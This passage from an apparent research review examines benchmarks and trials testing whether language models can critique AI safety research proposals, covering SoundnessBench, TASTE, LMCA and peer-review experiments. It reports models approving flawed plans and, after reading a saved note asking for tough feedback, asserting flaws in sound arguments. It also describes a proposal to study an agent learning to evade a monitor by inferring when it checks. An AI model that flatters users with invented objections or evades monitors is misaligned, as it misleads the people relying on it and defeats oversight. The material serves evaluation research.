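| **Mean of all 12** | **74%** | **92%** | **20%** | **36%** |

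The models approved nearly everything under the standard prompt, but rejected most proposals, including most of the sound ones, under the harsh prompt. GPT-5.4, the most discerning model under the standard prompt, rejected all 1,099 proposals under the harsh one. It may simply have followed the instructions, because a short summary of a paper is always incomplete.

The results were similar when proposals were classified by the experts' labels. Switching from the standard prompt to the harsh one cut the models' approval of unsound proposals from 65 to 15 per cent, and of sound proposals from 91 to about 33 per cent.

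Ho and colleagues checked several other explanations for the models' leniency. Masking the names of methods hardly changed the approval rates, so the models were probably not recognising the papers. Training a model to be agreeable didn't seem to be the cause either, since Qwen 3.5 was just as lenient without instruction training as with it. A system that searched the literature before scoring each proposal still approved about two-thirds of the unsound ones at its best setting.

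They also tried rules that ignored the proposals' content. One rule, based only on length, correctly classified 58.5 per cent of the unsound proposals and 63.3 per cent of the sound ones, for an average of 61 per cent. The 12 models averaged 59 per cent, though GPT-5.4 did clearly better than the rule, at 70 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the researchers used the correct labels to choose its cut-off.

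### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how many flawed proposals were in the batch. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are flawed and a model judges them at the average rates under the standard prompt.

Flawed proposals approved = 40 × 0.740 ≈ 30

Sound proposals approved = 60 × 0.918 ≈ 55

Share of approved proposals that are flawed = 30 ÷ 85 ≈ 35 per cent

A proposal had a 40 per cent chance of being flawed before the model read it. After the model approves it, the chance is still 35 per cent, so the team has learned very little.

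Under the harsh prompt:

Flawed proposals approved = 40 × 0.199 ≈ 8

Sound proposals approved = 60 × 0.362 ≈ 22

Share of approved proposals that are flawed = 8 ÷ 30 ≈ 27 per cent

The approved set is better, but the team has lost 38 of its 60 sound proposals. That loss would be bearable if, as Leike argues, a model can write more proposals. Even so, more than a quarter of the proposals the team funded would be flawed.

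The standard prompt rejects about 15 proposals, of which 10 are flawed, so its precision is 68 per cent but its recall is only 26 per cent. The harsh prompt rejects about 70, of which 32 are flawed. This raises recall to 80 per cent but lowers precision to 46 per cent, barely better than the 40 per cent the team would get by rejecting proposals at random. A rejection from a lenient critic is therefore a good reason to look at the proposal again, but one from a harsh critic is very weak evidence of a flaw.

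The models behind these averages differed greatly. With the harsh prompt, Opus 4.6 would approve 51 of the 100 proposals, and 22 per cent of those would be flawed. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 would approve 59, and 24 per cent of those would be flawed. The harsh prompt helped Opus 4.6 separate good proposals from flawed ones but made GPT-5.4 useless, so a team would have to test its own model and prompt on proposals the team already understood.

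A critic's approval is less reliable when most of the proposals in a batch are flawed, as might happen when a model has written hundreds of them. If 80 out of 100 were flawed, the average model with the standard prompt would approve 78, and 76 per cent of those would be flawed.

### Why crude flaws are easy and natural ones are not

Ho and colleagues also planted flaws in 100 sound proposals by replacing the datasets and measurements with ones from a different field. A proposal about speech, for example, might now plan to test its idea on data unrelated to speech. GPT-5.4 approved 77 per cent of the originals but only 1 per cent of the damaged versions. Its verdicts clearly depended on what the proposals said, yet it approved 35 per cent of the unsound proposals whose flaws had not been planted.

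A natural flaw usually comes with real strengths, so the model has to decide whether the flaw outweighs them, which it doesn't have to do for a crude mismatch, where the experiment obviously can't test the hypothesis. One unsound proposal in the benchmark was for a speech system that would learn from sound and video but run on sound alone. The proposal claimed that the system would need less computing power than one that used both, but listed no measurement of it. GPT-5.4 called this omission important but still approved the proposal, citing the variety of tasks and the sensible baselines. Opus 4.6 also noticed the omission, but suggested that the measurements might be implicitly covered.

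Another proposal was to build a small language model that could do many tasks without extra training for each, and to compare it with much larger models. Its training data included examples of the tasks in the test, which reviewers thought made the comparison unfair. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the plan as highly rigorous. GPT-5.4 raised doubts about fairness and contamination, but concluded that the plan was closer to "high" than "low".

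The categories the models had to choose from may be part of the problem. The prompt's "low" category is for generally poor work, and a polished plan with one fatal flaw doesn't look generally poor. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models may take "high" to mean only that nothing is fundamentally wrong. It might work better to ask the models whether any single flaw would prevent the experiment from supporting its conclusion, however good the rest of the plan is. Ho and colleagues didn't try this.

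### Objections created by a request for bluntness

A user can make a critic harsher without meaning to. Many AI assistants now save notes about their users and load them in later conversations. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when such a note records a wish for tough feedback.

In the first conversation, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, and complained of being reassured when they needed their mistakes corrected. The model replied and saved a note. In a new conversation, with the note loaded, the user asked for brief comments on an argument. The researchers used 40 arguments that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6, two of the models in the study, had both rated sound.

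Without notes, the five Claude models asserted a flaw in at most 4 per cent of the arguments. With notes, Sonnet 5 asserted one in about 65 per cent, Opus 4.7 in 61, Fable 5 in 54 and Opus 4.8 in 46. One argument proposed serving both existing and new customers instead of treating them as a binary choice. Without a note, Opus 4.7 praised the argument for rejecting a false dichotomy. After reading a note about a student who wanted strict marking, it said the argument attacked a straw man because nobody had said the choice was binary.

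The notes also led all five models to mark down correct mathematical proofs, which have an objectively right grade. GPT-5.6 shifted in the same direction, but only slightly. Liang and colleagues tested these notes only on good work, so the notes might also have helped the models catch more real errors. They didn't test research proposals, but the result fits the harsh prompt's effect on them. A team that wants independent criticism should start the critic in a fresh session with no saved notes and occasionally give it a proposal known to be sound.

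### Newer models

The most recent models in SoundnessBench are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so its error rates probably overstate those of current models. On Tampered ML, Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 43 per cent of pairs and Opus 5 on 78 per cent. Given that improvement, Opus 5 would probably do at least somewhat better on SoundnessBench too. But lenient approval depends partly on a model's threshold for approving a proposal, and a more capable model could still set that threshold too low. Neither paper tests models newer than Opus 5 and Fable 5.

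*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) describes a related experiment that did include a newer model. It took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them before. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

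This concerns novelty, not soundness, but it suggests that even the best models may not express their judgement accurately in an ordinary written critique. Zyskind largely fixed the problem by asking for the judgement separately, checking the cited papers one at a time, and building the answer from the results. With this method, 95 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's answers stated that a question was open. Before reading the full critique, a team could likewise ask a critic for a plain verdict on whether the experiment supports its conclusion.

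### What planted flaws cannot measure

A planted flaw gives testers only one objection they know is right. In Tampered ML, the original proposal may also have flaws, since it only has to be sounder than the altered one. If a critic objects to the original, testers can't tell whether it has raised a false alarm or found a real flaw that the paper's authors and reviewers missed. They can measure recall for the planted flaws, but they would need experts to check every other objection to measure precision.

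The benchmark also can't predict how often a critic will fail on real proposals, because nobody knows how common each type of flaw is there. Suppose a critic catches 90 per cent of data leaks and 50 per cent of confounded comparisons. Its recall is 70 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 54 per cent if nine in ten real flaws are confounded comparisons. Real proposals may also have several weaknesses that interact, and some design choices are so close that researchers would have to run both experiments to learn which is better.

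A more serious problem is that somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it. Opus 4.6 planned the flaws in Tampered ML, and models did most of the checking. If these models share a blind spot, the benchmark leaves out the flaws they miss, and a critic that misses the same flaws loses no points. Human reviewers don't fully solve this, since they see only the flaws that the models proposed. Natural flaws that were found later, like those behind the corrections and retractions in SPOT, are better evidence on this point, although flaws that nobody has found are still missing.

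Both benchmarks also work best where experts agree. Ho and colleagues dropped papers from SoundnessBench when reviewers disagreed about soundness. This makes the test fairer but removes many of the cases that make alignment proposals hard to judge. Tampered ML still contains some flaws that experts would dispute, but a model's score on those pairs is weak evidence of its judgement. If half the experts in a field thought instructed lies were an adequate substitute for spontaneous ones, SoundnessBench would probably leave out the lie-detector proposal. Tampered ML could include it, but would count one side of the dispute as correct.

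## Can critics judge which objections and proposals matter?

Dropping disputed proposals from a test makes it fairer, but funders still have to choose between them. Two experienced researchers might both notice that the lie-detector team instructed its model to tell every lie in the study, but disagree about whether the study deserves a month of work. Testers have no established correct answer for scoring a critic on such a choice, so they usually use experts' opinions instead.

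Scoring a critic against experts' judgements works only if the experts tend to agree with one another. Suppose researchers choose between pairs of proposals and agree half the time, as they would by flipping coins. A critic with excellent judgement and a critic that guessed would then both score about 50 per cent against their answers. Testers need to measure how often experts agree before they can learn anything about the critic from its score.

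### Where TASTE's proposals come from

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark, released in August 2026, for choosing between AI safety proposals. The benchmark began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. In one question, a developer's defences do well on benchmarks but keep failing against new attacks once in use. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45.

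For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals in batches of four and kept the best of each batch. A model scored the remaining 20 on how closely each resembled any of the 93 human proposals. The team had found this resemblance to be a rough guide to quality. An AI agent, with some human feedback, picked three that were good and different from one another. A model then rewrote each one ten times, and another model picked the best version, which was about 200 to 250 words long. This left 135 proposals across all the questions.

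One of them would test whether an AI agent gets better at evading a monitor by working under it. The agent might notice delays, for example, and infer when the monitor is checking its work. The plan would compare attacks by a model that knows only the monitor's design with attacks by a model that has also seen records of its own earlier sessions.

### Ten researchers, alone and then in pairs

Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them read the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They were told to overlook faults that a team could easily fix, such as the choice of dataset.

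The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each person revised their own scores. They had about six minutes per proposal for reading and four for discussion.

The two pairs worked separately, so Baig and colleagues could compare their preferences. Agreement between the pairs rose, which would not have happened if partners had merely given in to each other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
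|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement in agreement, from 53 to 68 per cent, comes from both discussing the proposals and discarding every judgement made without strong confidence. Discussion alone did not help overall, but it seems to have helped among the confident judgements, because averaging the partners' original scores produced only 57 per cent agreement. The 68 per cent figure is based on only 58 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 12 points. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement with the other pair rose by only 2 points.

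A model sorted 129 of the recorded disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one person had misread the proposal. In 9 per cent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up problems like these. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems would behave or how well a technique would work, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently. For example, one researcher might expect instructed lies to look like spontaneous ones inside a model, while another doesn't. Four minutes of talking may reveal that disagreement, but they would need an experiment to settle it.

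Low agreement can also produce misleading results. In a side study without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred model-written proposals to human ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so this result doesn't show that the two kinds were equally good. The researchers might have produced it even if one kind had been much better.

People who work on the problem full time can also misjudge proposals, or at least disagree with their colleagues about them. In December 2025, the team picked the two it considered best from 40 AI-written proposals and entered them, unlabelled, in the Fellows Program's real selection process. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

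### How well another researcher would do

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The two proposals could come from different questions, which gave many more pairs. There were 166 in total, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

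They then estimated how often another researcher would give the same answer. Often no single other person had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer. Suppose that person preferred proposal X to proposal Y. Two other researchers gave X a 4 and a 2, and two gave Y a 2 and a 3. There are four possible draws:

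- X gets 4 and Y gets 2, which agrees with the answer.
- X gets 4 and Y gets 3, which agrees.
- X gets 2 and Y gets 2, which is a tie and doesn't count.
- X gets 2 and Y gets 3, which disagrees.

Two of the three draws that count match the answer. Agreement was 77 per cent across the 85 pairs that were not tied.

This estimate is less precise than it looks, because other ways of dropping the repeated proposals would have given anything from 70 to 82 per cent. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly underestimates agreement, because people use the five-point scale differently. But they tested their filters on the same data, which could make the estimate too high. Three researchers set 79 of the 92 answers, so the benchmark mostly reflects their taste.

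### Most models score near chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results:

| Judge | Agreement with the answers |
|---|---|
| Researchers (estimated) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |
| **Mean of all 19 models** | **52%** |

With only 92 pairs, luck makes a large difference.

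Margin of error for a judge who guesses = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 10 percentage points

A judge who guesses will therefore usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. If 19 judges guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60 per cent, which is what Fable 5 scored.

Some other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48 per cent at its lowest level of effort to 60 at its highest, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. When the four most repeated proposals were removed, it got 62 per cent on the remaining 52 pairs. The researchers' estimated agreement on those pairs was about 70 per cent, so the gap between them and the best model shrank from 17 points to 8.

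The wording of the task also made a big difference for some models. In the main test, the model had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues instead asked for the model's own view, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 per cent and Sonnet 5's fell from 52 to 46, so the ranking of the models means little.

The comparison also favours the human researchers, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague. In comments on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Researchers' first impressions would be a better comparison for a model working alone. Another commenter thought that neither side had enough time, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web. A funder would want to know how well researchers and models can each judge a proposal after an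 hour with it and the earlier papers.

### Fixation on the question

The researchers and the models were given the same instructions, to judge the quality of each proposal and not how closely it answered the question. The models often did not follow them. When both proposals answered the same question, 42 per cent of the models' explanations relied mainly on how closely the proposals answered it, compared with 5 per cent when the questions differed.

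Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs with different questions, but on only 31 per cent of the 18 pairs with the same question. A score that far below 50 per cent suggests that it was using a standard that tended to favour the opposite choice from the researchers'. When the question was hidden, its score on the 18 pairs rose to 47 per cent. Five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points, and 16 of the 19 models tested improved. Eighteen pairs is a very small test, and most of the models rose only to about chance, but the change was consistent across models from different companies.

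A team could easily run into this problem by asking which study would best help developers catch a lying model. A critic may choose the lie-detector proposal because that is its stated goal. A study of whether instructed lies resemble spontaneous ones seems to answer the question less directly, but it might be much more valuable. The team could hide its question from the critic and ask it to compare the proposals again.

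Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, easier to complete, and more novel. The models tended to choose the proposals they judged more important, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83, but the researchers' choices correlated only weakly with those judgments (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models judged more novel (0.36 to 0.51), while the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. So at least part of the problem seems to be how models weigh a proposal's qualities, as it was in Tampered ML, where models often identified a flaw and then dismissed it.

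### Why objections are easier to rate

Testers can instead ask experts to rate objections. Cooper and colleagues did this for LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset behind the conceptual reasoning judge. It contains positions on philosophy, AI safety and other subjects, with critiques of each. The researchers argue that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, for example, but both sides widely accept that certain arguments are important.

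In one of their examples, the position is that purely factual premises can establish what someone ought to do. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both premises seem to be factual, and the conclusion is a moral claim.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if she were wrong about marriage. Three experts scored this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is that the second premise is partly a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this one between 0.95 and 1. A reader can see that the second critique is better without deciding whether facts can ever establish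 a moral conclusion. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the first critique 0.9.

Raters also have less to disagree about when they know what the author has already conceded. For example, the objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of happiness is reasonable in general but irrelevant if the author has limited the theory to finite cases.

### Seven ratings and one multiplication

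Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on the claims under attack;
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness, or how much of what it says is true;
- clarity, or whether a careful reader can work out what it means;
- dead weight, or how much of it adds nothing to the argument;
- single issue, or whether it keeps to one point;
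- overall quality.

The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which measures how much of the position the critique refutes. Here is how that might work for three objections to the lie-detector proposal, with invented ratings:

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team instructed the model to tell every lie | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The team will train the probe only once | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
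| The model will learn to hide its lies from the probe | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the ratings gives a high score only to an objection that attacks something important and succeeds. Adding them would give the false objection 0.9 and the minor one 1.0, as if they were almost equally useful.

Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a common source of disagreement between raters. One rater might read the objection about training runs as a mostly unsuccessful attack on the whole study (centrality 0.9, strength 0.1), while another reads it as a successful attack on a minor detail (centrality 0.1, strength 0.9). The product is 0.09 either way. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about centrality and strength separately.

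### Scoring a judge on three critiques

Cooper and colleagues scored judges by weighted ranking error, the measure later used for the conceptual reasoning judge. The penalty for ranking two critiques of the same position in the wrong order is the gap between the expert's ratings of them, and the penalty for a tie is half that gap.

Suppose an expert gives the good critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument a score of 1.0 and the bad one 0. A third critique, invented for this example, is that nobody's beliefs are all true. This is a fair point but barely weakens the argument, so the expert gives it 0.2. A model gives the good critique 0.8, the bad one 0.9 and the third 0.3.

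| Pair | Gap in the expert's ratings | Model's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and third | 0.8 | Right | 0 |
| Good and bad | 1.0 | Wrong | 1.0 |
| Third and bad | 0.2 | Wrong | 0.2 |

Weighted ranking error = (0 + 1.0 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.40

Guessing would give an average error of 0.33 on these critiques. The model did worse because it overrated one bad critique. If its only mistake had been to swap the third critique with the bad one, its error would have been 0.07.

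This measure doesn't show whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. A judge could rank every critique correctly while rating them all above 0.8, and a team that relied on its ratings would think every objection was fatal.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings by August 2026. The index combines LMCA with two other benchmarks. ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example by checking that it never rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions where others can predict the model's actions or where the model interacts with copies of itself.

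The published LMCA score no longer uses the ranking error. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that it is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts' ratings vary somewhat at random, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index and the other two benchmarks 20 per cent each, so the highest score anyone could expect is about 91:

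0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 had the highest score in August, at 73.6. Its LMCA score must have been at least 56, even if it scored 100 on the other two benchmarks ((73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6). Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the best models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

### Why models look better on LMCA than on TASTE

Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index but scored 51 per cent on TASTE. Part of the gap comes from how the two benchmarks report results. If ratings followed a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.56 would pick the better of two critiques about 69 per cent of the time. That is well above 51 per cent, so the reporting difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The conversion is rough because LMCA has many bad critiques and its ratings don't follow a bell curve.

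The tasks also require different skills. An LMCA judge sees the position and the critique and mostly has to work out whether the critique refutes the position. A TASTE judge must also guess what an experiment will find and how much the result will matter, and the researchers disagreed most often about these two questions. The instructions differ as well. An LMCA critique can earn a high rating for exposing a loophole that the author could easily close, whereas TASTE's researchers ignored easily fixed faults. A direct test would have the same experts choose between proposals and rate critiques of them, then check whether a model did better on the critiques.

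Another possible explanation is how TASTE selected its proposals. Language models had already judged them over several rounds and removed most of the ones that looked weak to a model. The remaining differences may be the ones that models are worst at detecting. LMCA, by contrast, still contains many bad critiques, including some that a model can easily reject. Researchers could test this explanation by rating some of the proposals that Opus 4.6 rejected and checking whether models do better on those.

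LMCA also relies heavily on one rater, Emery Cooper of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. She rated all but 16 of the critiques, and more than half have no second rater. Models may match one careful person's ratings more easily than those of several hurried people. Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the best AI judges, which could have moved some of her ratings towards theirs.

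Some evidence suggests that her ratings reflect more than personal taste. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated in the 2025 version, his ratings differed from her first ones by an average of 0.14, while GPT-5's differed by 0.21. Four to six people also rated about 50 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven to eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. These raters had far more time for discussion than TASTE's researchers, who had about four minutes per proposal. But most of them worked together on the dataset, so they may share assumptions that outsiders would question.

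Finally, a judge might do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote a critique. Critiques written by models are mostly weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. TASTE offers no such clue because one system wrote all its proposals in the same format. The rewording test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is evidence against the judge relying on exact phrases, but not against it relying on other clues to who wrote a critique.

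### Can agreement show that a critic is better than the experts?

It can, if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose each TASTE researcher has an independent 87 per cent chance of choosing the better proposal. Two researchers will agree if they are both right or both wrong:

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77 per cent

A judge who was always right would agree with the researchers' answers 87 per cent of the time. A model that reached 85 per cent would therefore probably have better judgement than the individual researchers who set the answers, because it would avoid random mistakes that each of them makes.

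This stops working if the experts all make the same mistake. Suppose 20 pairs in a test of 100 depend on whether instructed lies can stand in for spontaneous ones, and every expert wrongly believes they can. The experts agree on all 20, so the testers are especially confident in those answers. A critic that gets everything right would score 80, while one that shares the experts' mistake could score 100. A developer who trained or selected critics by this score would favor the worse one.

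More discussion wouldn't reveal a mistake shared by all the reviewers, because none of them would disagree. Agreement is therefore a reasonable standard for catching the random errors of tired or hurried reviewers, but it can't detect the systematic errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### What a record of outcomes would need

Some researchers have tried to score judgement against what happened later. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the benchmark's creators suspected that citations were a poor measure of research taste. In comments on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about the benchmark, they said a key weakness was the lack of a comparison with people. *Proof of Time* gives models only evidence from before a cut-off date and asks them to forecast citations, awards, changes in researchers'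 interests and benchmark records. These outcomes are easy to check, but a flawed lie detector could collect many citations before anyone noticed the flaw.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) compares models' suggestions with the experiments that researchers really ran. It took four AI safety papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to suggest up to 64 further experiments each. Together, the models suggested all eight of the hidden experiments in one paper, but only two of the seven in another. The score measures only recall, because it doesn't penalize useless suggestions. It also still treats the experts as right, so a model would get no credit for suggesting an essential test that the researchers had forgotten.

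To build a better record, a critic and a group of researchers would each choose between pairs of proposals and write down their reasons before anyone ran the experiments. A funder would then pay for both studies in each pair where they disagreed, since the other pairs can't show which of them has better judgement. People who didn't know which study each side had chosen would decide from the results which had been more useful. If the critic had made the better choice in 28 of 40 disagreements, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had better judgement, because a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

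The funder would have to pay for studies that the experts had rejected, because otherwise it would never learn which good proposals they had missed. Forty pairs means 80 studies. If each had the Fellows Program's computing budget of $15,000 a month for four months, they could cost up to $4.8 million, excluding salaries. AI agents could run some of them much more cheaply, but mainly those that can be scored automatically, where judging proposals in advance matters least.

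Somebody would still have to decide which results were useful, and experts might disagree about that too. The critic and the researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by making specific predictions. For the lie-detector proposal, they could predict whether the probe would catch at least half of a model's unprompted lies when tested on cases where a log of the model's actions shows that it lied. Other researchers could check this prediction within months. It would be harder to check whether the result would hold for a much more capable model that was trying to avoid detection.

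## Do critiques help people make better research decisions?

A critic helps a funder only if its objections lead someone to make a better decision. Suppose a critic identifies the fatal flaw in 80 of 100 flawed proposals. If readers skim its critiques, or miss the fatal objection among nine minor ones, they may act on only 30 of the 80. They may also believe its false objections to some sound proposals. The critic would do well on a benchmark but might not improve the funder's decisions.

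Few experiments have measured whether critiques help people make better research decisions. Conferences have tried AI feedback on thousands of papers, but they mostly recorded whether reviewers used or liked it. Experiments that measured the accuracy of people's decisions have been smaller, and mostly about other decisions, such as whom to hire.

### Conference reviewers with AI feedback

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the ICLR 2025 conference. The system read human reviewers' comments on papers and suggested changes where a comment was vague or unprofessional, or asked about something the paper already explained. The researchers randomly selected about 22,500 reviews for feedback and left a similar number without it.

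Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews, all from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, with the originals. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. Authors' replies were also 6 per cent longer.

The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of accuracy anyway, because a conference could choose better papers without accepting more of them. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the accepted papers were better. They also designed the system to improve existing comments, not add new ones. If a reviewer of the lie-detector proposal had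 complained only about the single training run, the system would have helped make that complaint more specific.

AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every paper a full AI review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI reviews included no scores, and human reviewers still did their usual work.

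Every paper got an AI review, so the organisers had no control group. Their evidence about readers comes from a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors, and some found them too long.

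Of the responses from committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. 14 per cent agreed that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. That might be reasonable, since a good reviewer doesn't need to change their mind about most papers. But nobody checked whether those who changed their minds were right to do so.

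Other conferences have used AI agents to check whether published results can be reproduced. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that authors at two of them, ICML and MLSys, corrected or clarified problems the checks had found. The ICML organisers also had to withdraw a claim that one paper's result was wrong, because the check had compared running times in different units. A funder could guard against false objections in a similar way by letting a proposal's authors respond to the critique first, but the authors are less likely to point out a flaw that the critic missed.

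### Models that argue with groups

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three strangers used an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. This was a hidden-profile problem, in which the information needed to choose correctly was divided among the group's members. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) chose the best candidate. When a model joined the chat, 26 of 46 did (57 per cent), and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately. The model had not seen the candidates' ratings, so it could not reveal the answer.

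However, the model also summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak, and the experiment did not test these roles separately from playing devil's advocate. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. Part of the model's effect may therefore have been to help people agree on an answer that most of them had already found.

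In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of objections alone. They asked 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and showed them predictions from an AI system they had deliberately trained on biased data. Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions based on GPT-3.5, which challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's opinion, and either asked a few questions at the start or argued throughout.

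Only the version that kept arguing against the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate (p = 0.047). With four versions to test, a result like this is fairly likely to turn up by luck:

Chance of at least one false positive in four independent tests = 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent

The four tests shared a control group, so they were not independent and the figure is approximate. The finding needs to be replicated, preferably with a newer model.

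The groups that predicted most accurately also rated their own performance lowest and were least satisfied with the information their teammates gave them. People's satisfaction with a critic may therefore be a poor measure of whether it helps them.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Counterarguments from a model improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. When the model instead passed on the junior's own objections anonymously, juniors took part more but felt less safe. The study did not set out to measure whether the groups decided correctly, which limits what it can show about whether critiques improve decisions. In a related study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior said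 that if the outcome would be the same either way, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI.

### When help made people miss errors

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to research review. The trial randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social-science results and find errors in the code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as a collaborator, and some had ChatGPT do most of the work.

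The teams without AI and the assisted teams reproduced about the same share of the results, 94 and 91 per cent, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. The AI-led teams reproduced only 37 per cent of the results. In an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), the assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams.

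That version came out in January 2025, so the teams used models that are now very old. A current model would probably find many more of the errors itself. The assisted teams may have missed errors because they checked less carefully, and it is less clear that a better model would change that. They may instead have lost time writing prompts and reading answers. People working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, which gives some reason to suspect that people look less hard once they have a model's list.

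### What AI reviews pay attention to

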